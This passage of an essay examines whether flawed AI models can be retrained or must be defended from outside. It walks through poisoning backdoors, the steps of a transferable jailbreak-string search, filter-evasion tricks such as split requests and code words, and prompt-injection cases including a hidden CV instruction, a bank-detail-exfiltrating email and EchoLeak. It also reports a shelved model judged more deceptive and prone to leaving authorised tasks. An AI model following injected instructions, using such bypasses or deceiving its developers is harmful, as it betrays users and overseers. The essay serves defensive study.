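A second run also costs much less than developing the model did. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, of which about $500 million paid for final runs. That sum covered the final runs for all the models it released, so repeating one run would have cost less.

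These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that might have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would be about 12%. All three shares also leave out salaries. Cottier and colleagues put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing the four models they studied in detail. Most of that work went into finding out what to train and how, which a developer repeating the run would already know.

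How much a developer saves by reusing its original training recipe depends on the repair. If it only has to delete some poisoned documents, it can use nearly the same recipe. If it has to remove a whole subject or change the training method, it will need new experiments to check that the model still performs well. Either way, it has to repeat the post-training, because the old post-training changed weights that retraining replaces.

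This weakens the claim that retraining is rarely an option, but only for a few companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News, and $225 million is less than 0.3% of that. A university or hospital that finds a flaw in a large model it has downloaded is unlikely to be able to retrain it. Zingg and colleagues point out that very few organisations could retrain a leading model, even with its published data and code, because they would also need to reproduce the developer's hardware and software. Most users therefore depend on the developer to decide that fixing their problem is worth the money.

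Better training methods may bring the price down faster than better chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' scores on many tests to estimate that improved methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match today's $225 million model for about $92 million in six months and $37 million in a year.

But those savings come from using a new recipe, which would produce a different model that scored about as well, and nobody would know in advance which new flaws it had. Waiting for lower prices also keeps the flawed model in use. If the flaw is dangerous, six months of exposure could easily cost more than the $133 million saved.

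### New releases with old foundations

Developers already train new models regularly for commercial reasons. A developer that is about to pretrain a model anyway can leave bad documents out of the data at little extra cost. But many releases involve only new post-training of an existing model, so frequent releases don't necessarily make this repair routine.

One clue is a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, while their scores on the same index were 127, 142.5 and 149. Most of those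 gains evidently came after pretraining. If three models share one pretrained base, poison in that base can reach customers through all three.

Similar losses don't prove that two models share a base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI described GPT-4o, which came out between them, as a newly trained model, so separate training runs can reach about the same loss. Outsiders usually can't tell from a model's name or loss whether the developer trained it from scratch.

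Pretraining has picked up since then. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, shows losses falling steeply in 2026, and thezvi dates the change to GPT-5.3. To lower the loss this much, OpenAI must have pretrained new models or continued pretraining existing ones. The commenter on backslashN's post thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably continuing with existing models. Unlike a developer that trains from scratch, one that continues from old weights starts with whatever the model learned from the old data. That could include a backdoor, though further pretraining might weaken it.

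Frequent releases also make an emergency retraining run less useful. Suppose a flaw does $50 million of harm a month, a clean replacement is due in four months, and an emergency run would take three months including tests. The emergency run would cost $225 million and prevent only one month of harm, or $50 million. The developer would do better to restrict the flawed model and fix the problem in the next one. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, because people can keep running the old copy for years after a clean one appears.

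### What developers have done

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed errors in the training of several finished models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's processes as inadequate. Neither company is known to have retrained or withdrawn a model because of these errors, and OpenAI said it was working to prevent more of them.

Those decisions look like OpenAI's in 2020. The developer finds a mistake, studies its effects, publishes the findings and keeps the model. That can be reasonable if the effects are small, but outsiders then depend heavily on the developer's own estimate of the harm, because they can't compare the model with one trained correctly.

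OpenAI made a more expensive choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company shelved the model after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

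Here OpenAI treated the money already spent as a sunk cost and gave up the income it expected from the release. But the model had no customers yet, so nobody lost a product they relied on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Less than two months is very little time to pretrain such a model from scratch, post-train it and test it, so OpenAI had probably either begun the newer model before it shelved the older one or reused part of the earlier work. The case shows that a developer will abandon a finished model over its behaviour, but it isn't clear evidence of a developer retraining a model to fix a flaw.

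Moonshot, the Chinese developer, acted even earlier, removing material about cyberattacks from the data before it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would be less useful to criminals. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still well above the previous model's 33%.

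The removal lowered Kimi's test score by just over a tenth. The score rose by 48 percentage points, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill and the ability to work through a long problem, and Moonshot could hardly have removed those without ruining the product. A lower score may still mean that some attacks fail, and the precaution was worth taking before release because Moonshot published the weights in November and can't recall them.

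None of these developers retrained a released model from scratch to close a security hole. They left errors alone, stopped a model before release or changed the data before training began. Companies don't disclose every training run, so one may have retrained a model for this reason, but no well-known example shows how well it works.

### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Filtering can achieve more when the target is a body of specialised facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The researchers wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they filtered the training data in two stages:

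1. A quick program searched every document for terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. Documents without enough of those terms went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model read the documents that the first program had flagged and judged whether each one really contained dangerous information. This saved many harmless documents that merely used the same vocabulary.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

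The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand. A filtered model has to learn the material from the beginning, but a little fine-tuning is often enough to restore what a model has unlearned.

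The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may find what its developer left out. A patient attacker with enough data could also keep training past 300 million tokens. The models were small, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing material from ordinary biology.

A developer should therefore decide what to leave out of the training data before the first training run, when filtering adds less than 1% to the computing needed. But it is hard to know what to remove. The developer may not foresee a danger that becomes obvious a year later, and a biologist working on vaccines may need the same facts as somebody making a weapon.

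### Which flaws would come back?

Whether retraining removes a flaw depends on where the flaw came from and whether the developer can change that part of the training.

| Flaw | What the developer can change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned documents that someone has found | Delete the documents | Gone, if too few others remain |
| Backdoor from poison that nobody has found | Nothing specific | It returns |
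| A private passage that the model recites | Delete every copy of the passage | Gone, or much rarer |
| Backdoor hidden in the random starting numbers | Draw new numbers that nobody has tampered with | Gone |
| Specialised dangerous knowledge | Filter it out | Much weaker, unless the model can look it up |
| General skill at hacking | Remove material about attacks | Somewhat weaker |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections | No single cause to remove | New ones work, and some old ones may too |

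Retraining has the best chance of removing a flaw when the developer can identify the poisoned training data. The developer may not have to find all of it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not. Deleting 150 of the 250 before retraining would have left too few for that attack. Other attacks may need fewer documents, so stopping the search there would be risky.

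Retraining on the same data won't remove the flaw if developers haven't found the poison, because the new model learns from the same documents. Collecting fresh data might drop some poisoned pages but pick up others, since an attacker can keep posting them. Once developers find the poison, they should also look for its source and block everything else from it.

Jailbreaks are much less likely to disappear. Suppose that an attack works on one model, A. If the weakness were an accident of A's training, the attack should have no special advantage against a separately trained model, B:

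Pr(works on B | works on A) ≈ Pr(works on B)

The expression on the left is the chance that an attack works on B, given that it works on A. Researchers have often found it to be much larger than the one on the right. They call this transfer, and it suggests that the two models share a weakness.

An early experiment came close to testing whether retraining would remove the flaw. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues trained separate networks on two halves of a collection of handwritten digits. They then made tiny changes to images until one network misread them. Many of those images also fooled a network trained on the other half. Changing the network's design didn't reliably protect it either.

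Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs of ten kinds of object and altered each one very slightly until a trained network misclassified it. A picture might still look like a dog to a person, for example, while the network classified it as a cat. They then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures. The new network classified about 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

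The subtle patterns that fooled the first network must therefore be real signs of a cat, even though people don't notice them. Any network trained on photographs of cats tends to learn these patterns, and an attacker can imitate them. Retraining on similar photographs would teach the new network the same patterns.

Language models are more complicated, but attacks transfer between them too. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open-weight models to build short strings of odd-looking text. They worked roughly as follows:

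1. They added a string to a set of harmful requests and measured how likely the open models were to begin their answers with agreement.
2. They used the weights to calculate which changes to the string might make agreement more likely.
3. They tried a batch of these changes, kept the best one and repeated the process until the string worked on many requests and more than one model.
4. They sent the finished strings to commercial models whose weights they had never seen.

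When the researchers tried several strings on each request, at least one worked on GPT-3.5 about 87% of the time. Without a string, GPT-3.5 complied with about 2% of the requests. The attack worked roughly half the time on GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM-2, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. One of the open models was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models.

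Later studies found less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried such strings on 13 open models and got poor and inconsistent results. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, built images that jailbroke models able to read pictures, but the images almost never worked on models not used to build them. They transferred partially between versions saved at different points of the same training run, and between models that had the same pretraining and starting weights but slightly different later training.

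These results suggest that retraining from scratch could well stop a string or image fitted closely to the old weights from working. New post-training on the same pretrained base offers less protection, because the images did transfer in one similar situation. An attacker can also repeat the search on the new model.

Jailbreaks in ordinary language depend less on the exact weights. A thief who poses as a student of cryptography relies on honest students asking the same questions, and a new training run doesn't change that. FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that old jailbreaks stop working when a developer trains a model to resist them and adds good filters, but most of that work doesn't require new pretraining.

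AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested by December 2025, even though different companies had built them from different data and with different methods. That record is the best guide to what retraining would do, and two runs of the same recipe by the same company would be much more alike than those systems were. A developer that spent $225 million on a second run and changed nothing else would probably find that some published jailbreaks no longer worked and that a skilled team could soon find others.

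## How do security teams defend a model they cannot repair?

If retraining mostly replaces old jailbreaks with new ones, a security team has to assume that its model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The team can still limit the damage by controlling which data the model can read, which actions it can take and which of its answers reach anyone. These measures mitigate the flaw but don't remove it from the model. The case for them is clearest with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads.

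### Why SQL injection had a fix

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that programmers have already learned to prevent. Many websites store their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site builds each query by pasting whatever a visitor types after the words "find the customer named", a visitor who types a name followed by a command to delete every record may get the database to run that command.

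Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a fixed query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database therefore treats the text as a name, not as part of the command, whatever it contains.

Language models have no separate channel for commands, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In one example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next.

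Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. But the marks are also tokens, and training only changes how likely the model is to follow the wrong text. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat a defence that marks the untrusted text. David C is also wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

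David C presents this as a judgement about current models, not a proof. Somebody may yet build a model that handles instructions and data separately. Until then, the advice is to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Security specialists use "confused deputy" for a program that has more rights than an attacker and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. They can usually repair an ordinary program with this flaw, but with a language model they have to limit its rights instead.

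*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) divides defences into two kinds. Probabilistic defences, such as marking untrusted text, make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack can't work. For example, if a security team removes an assistant's ability to send email, no wording in a hostile message can restore it.

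Persistent attackers can often get past probabilistic defences. Exame's *O que é injeção de prompt* (2026) ("What is prompt injection") cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. Injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would work 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted much better than others. But a 63% success rate is far too high for an assistant that can make payments.

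### One hostile email

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, sent by an attacker, contains instructions in white text on a white background: find the company's bank details, forward them to an outside address and leave this out of the summary. If the model follows these instructions, the damage depends on what the company has allowed the assistant to do.

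| What the assistant may do | What the attacker gets | What the manager gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole mailbox and send to anyone | The bank details, and the manager sees nothing unusual | Nothing |
| Read the whole mailbox and write drafts, which the manager must send | A suspicious draft, which works only if the manager sends it | Some time |
| Read one message at a time and send nothing | A false or incomplete summary of that message | Searches across the mailbox, and automatic replies |

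The model makes the same mistake in all three cases. In the first, the assistant has what Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

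David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company can't search its mailbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This rule makes an assistant much less convenient, since people want it to connect a new message to everything else they have received.

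Requiring human approval has smaller drawbacks. Microsoft uses it in Outlook, where Copilot can draft a message but the user has to send it. Approval works only if people read what they approve. Someone who approves fifty drafts a day may well stop checking them, so it makes sense to save approval for risky steps, such as paying a new supplier.

Security teams can also easily overlook a way for data to leave the system. For example, an assistant that can't send email may still display images from the web, and an image's address can contain stolen text. When the user's browser fetches the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. After an outside researcher reported such a leak, Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and took similar steps against certain links. An attacker can also learn information from whether the assistant uses a certain tool, although this reveals only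 one yes-or-no answer at a time.

Criminals have started trying prompt injection. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that target both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

Narrow permissions make an assistant less useful, so researchers have looked for ways to let it do more without letting hostile text control it. Willison proposed using two models. One sees only the user's request and decides what to do, and the other reads untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this idea.

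Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the quarterly figures to the address in Dana's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find Dana's latest email, extract an address, fetch the figures, send them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to the second model, which can only return a value, in this case an address.
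3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, and only finance staff may read the figures.
4. Before anything goes out, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

If Dana's email contains a hidden order to forward the bank details, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the email can't add one. The attacker might instead write in Dana's name and supply the attacker's own address, so that the plan is correct but uses the wrong data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, points out that separating the two models may not stop this kind of attack. The labels are meant to catch it. The attacker isn't on the list of people who may read the figures, so the interpreter refuses to send them.

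The guarantee covers only what the rules cover. Someone has to decide who may read each file, and a careless rule would let the figures be sent to any address. The second model can still return a false summary. And if the manager says "do whatever Dana asks", the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of office tasks, such as handling email and bank payments, with hostile instructions planted in the data. A system using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in the test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds CaMeL much more secure than defences that mark the text or repeat the user's request, and predicts that the gap in completed tasks will narrow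 as models get better at planning and writing code.

This tradeoff is worthwhile for a company whose assistant handles money or private files. But AgentDojo is a fixed set of tasks, and the loss of usefulness will be greater where people mostly want an assistant to act on what it reads.

### Filters around a model

CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the harm is in the answer itself. Developers who run their own models defend against jailbreaks mainly by filtering inputs and outputs.

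Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built filters against requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic wrote rules about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It then had Claude use them to generate many sample requests and answers. Anthropic translated the samples into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks and trained two filters on the results, one for requests and one for answers.

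In more than 3,000 hours of trying, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak for an early version of the filters, but that version also blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 automatically written jailbreaks, and it cut the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

People then found ways around the filters. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together. Others told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that a filter applied only to the answer would not flag it. But these tricks also make the model less accurate, so a criminal who uses them gets worse advice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two attacks of this type lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74%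 to 49% and 32%.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the filter on requests with one that reads the request and the answer together, which makes code words easier to spot. This needed 50% more computing than the old filters. They reduced the computing needed by checking conversations in two stages. First, a probe applies a simple formula to the activations that Claude already produces as it writes. The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, and a separate filter model then helps to judge those conversations. In one example in the paper, a probe needs about 21,000 times fewer operations per token than a small separate model.

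| | 2025 filters | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 automated jailbreaks | 1 serious jailbreak in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found by people | One, in a public contest | None in 1,736 hours |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The probe is a practical use of interpretability. Security teams can use it without explaining what the weights do, as long as some pattern in the activations reliably accompanies harmful answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that these activations are harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's text, and that the probe and the separate filter catch different attacks.

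The reduction in computation is large and convincing, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38-point figure wasn't statistically significant, and Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older system. Starting from 0.073%, the drop would be about a third. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the filter was right to refuse.

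The evidence that security improved comes from even fewer cases. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older rate, they would have found three or four, but there is roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new system is no better. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

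The filters therefore work very well but can be broken, and they cover only a few subjects. Their one big advantage over training the main model to refuse is that when someone finds a new trick, Anthropic can add it to the rules and retrain a small filter without changing Claude. This advantage disappears with open-weight models, since anyone who runs the model can leave the filters out.

### Fixing EchoLeak without fixing the model

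Developers make some repairs to AI products outside the model, so these repairs look much like ordinary patches. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that it could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might look up that email, follow the instructions in it and put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically.

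Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak. It got past a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed links from answers and a restriction on which websites the software could contact. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes changes that removed certain links and images from incoming messages, and an option to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. These changes blocked a route for data to leave or limited what Copilot read, without requiring its model to get better at recognising hostile instructions. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything, and announced it on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no real attacks.

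The repair took about four months, compared with thirty days for curl's cookie bug, but it reached everyone at once. It did not end this type of flaw. Researchers reported a similar one in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool in June 2025, which OpenAI fixed in early August. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's security team might have seen no sign of the theft. In 2026 Microsoft published further flaws that could leak information from the same Copilot product, including *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, both of which it had already fixed on its servers.

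### Forty-one flaws with a model in the middle

EchoLeak is a single case. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger set, called LiLCVE, drawn from 2,888 published flaws in open-source AI software. Nearly all of the 2,888 were ordinary bugs unrelated to a model's behaviour. Only 41 required a model to take part in the attack, for example by writing a harmful command that another program then ran. Another 75 were in software that uses models but didn't depend on what the model did.

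AI repair agents tried to fix both groups of flaws, in 20 combinations of agent and model. On average, they fixed 25.8% of the 41 flaws, 10.8 percentage points less than their rate for the other 75. Human developers had also needed to change more code to fix the 41, a median of 43 lines compared with 14 for the others.

A failed repair to LlamaIndex, a tool for connecting models to data, shows why these flaws are difficult to fix. LlamaIndex let a model write SQL queries and ran them without checking. An attacker could get the model to write a query with the ATTACH command, which created files on the computer. An AI agent tried to fix this by blocking queries that contained dangerous words, but its fix also rejected harmless queries that happened to include "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead made the database block the ATTACH operation, which limited what the model's queries could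 do without relying on their wording.

"Harder to repair" therefore means harder for AI agents to repair, not impossible to fix. The software's developers had working patches for all 41 flaws, and every patch was outside the model. Every flaw had a patch partly because the researchers needed a fixed version of each program to test against, which excluded flaws that nobody could fix. They also replayed preset examples of harmful model output instead of running live models. The results are good evidence that developers can secure the point where a model's output reaches other software, but they don't apply to jailbreaks, where the text itself is what the attacker wants.

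### Constant testing and fast repair

Because Vassilev's proof rules out a permanent set of guardrails, NIST recommends three continuing tasks. Testers try to find new attacks before criminals do. Developers update the guardrails whenever a new attack is found. Operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Companies can automate some of the testing. Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, says in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* that a new model, an edited prompt or a change to an agent's settings should automatically trigger a standard series of attacks. This would catch an old jailbreak that had started working again, but companies would still need people to invent new ones.

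Attackers also leave traces, because they usually have to try several versions of an attack before one works. David C advises companies to record a model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and to investigate failed attempts to use a tool, which may be early signs of an attack. Microsoft (2026) has published a guide to investigating such records. For the manager's email assistant, recovery might mean stopping it from sending email, changing any exposed passwords and checking the records to find which messages the attacker reached.

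The programme's goal is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Suppose an attacker spends C dollars to find a jailbreak, earns v dollars a day from it and can use it for t days before the developer blocks it. The attack pays only if

v × t > C

If a jailbreak costs $20,000 to find and earns an attacker $2,000 a day (both figures are invented), it has to work for more than ten days to make a profit. Halving the time until the fix reduces the attacker's return on investment as much as doubling the cost of the search. So a developer that can't make its model much harder to break may still be able to make jailbreaks unprofitable for criminals by responding faster.

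This reasoning applies to attackers who want money and need to keep going. It offers little protection against someone who needs only one answer about a weapon, or a state that doesn't care about the cost. It also depends on the developer noticing the attack.

### Who should know about a flaw?

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, they normally tell the vendor first and keep quiet until a patch is ready. Lohn and Hoffman argue that this makes less sense for AI models, because the patch may never come. They want researchers to tell users and their security teams as well, so they know what risk they are accepting and can reduce it. A phone owner who knows that face recognition is easy to fool can turn it off or keep sensitive files elsewhere.

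Lohn and Hoffman's advice goes against the common practice among researchers and governments, who sometimes keep a flaw secret because no patch exists. They cite a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is unsupported or vulnerable by design, on the grounds that fixing one flaw in it brings no benefit. Applied to AI models, that policy could leave many users unaware of the danger.

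Between January and May 2025, companies that used Copilot could have reduced their exposure to EchoLeak by limiting which files the assistant could read, if they had known about the flaw. But a public warning would have told criminals about an unpatched flaw that they could exploit with only an email. In such a case, it seems better to warn customers that hostile emails can influence the assistant and to withhold the working attack until the fix is ready. Lohn and Hoffman went further and wanted more working attacks published, partly because attacks on machine learning rarely worked well outside the laboratory. That was a fair description in 2022, but EchoLeak worked on a product that thousands of companies used.

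### Haven't security teams done all this before?

A sceptic could reply that security teams have lived with flaws they couldn't patch for decades. Lohn and Hoffman themselves give two examples. Fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that became public in 2018, took a long time to arrive and slowed computers down. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service, which was particularly exposed because it still relied on Windows XP, an old system with no available patch.

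Microsoft similarly compares prompt injection to memory errors like the one in curl. Its engineers assume that some of these bugs will always remain, so they add protections that make the bugs hard to exploit. Designing an assistant so that a successful injection does no harm follows the same principle.

These precedents show that a flaw without a patch doesn't have to be a disaster. Teams can use existing methods to isolate the weak component, limit its access, watch it and plan for failure. Spectre is especially similar to prompt injection in one respect, which is that both exploit something people want. Spectre exploited a method that processors use to work faster, so the fixes slow processors down. Prompt injection exploits a model's ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language.

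The comparison makes hosted models look harder to defend than they are. Nobody could replace the world's processors overnight, and hospitals had to upgrade their old computers one by one, but Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer without asking them to do anything.

Prompt injection is harder to fix than Spectre or the health service's Windows problem. Engineers could explain how Spectre worked and change the design of later processors, and the health service could move to a supported version of Windows. A company worried about prompt injection has no safe version to upgrade to, because the next model will also read instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. The company can't simply disconnect the vulnerable part either, because the attack arrives in the emails and documents the model is there to read.

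David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. People had described the attack by the late 1990s, but websites came to depend on databases before most were protected, and a decade of break-ins followed. SQL injection is now rare on websites because programmers had a real fix. For prompt injection, they can only lower the risk. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.
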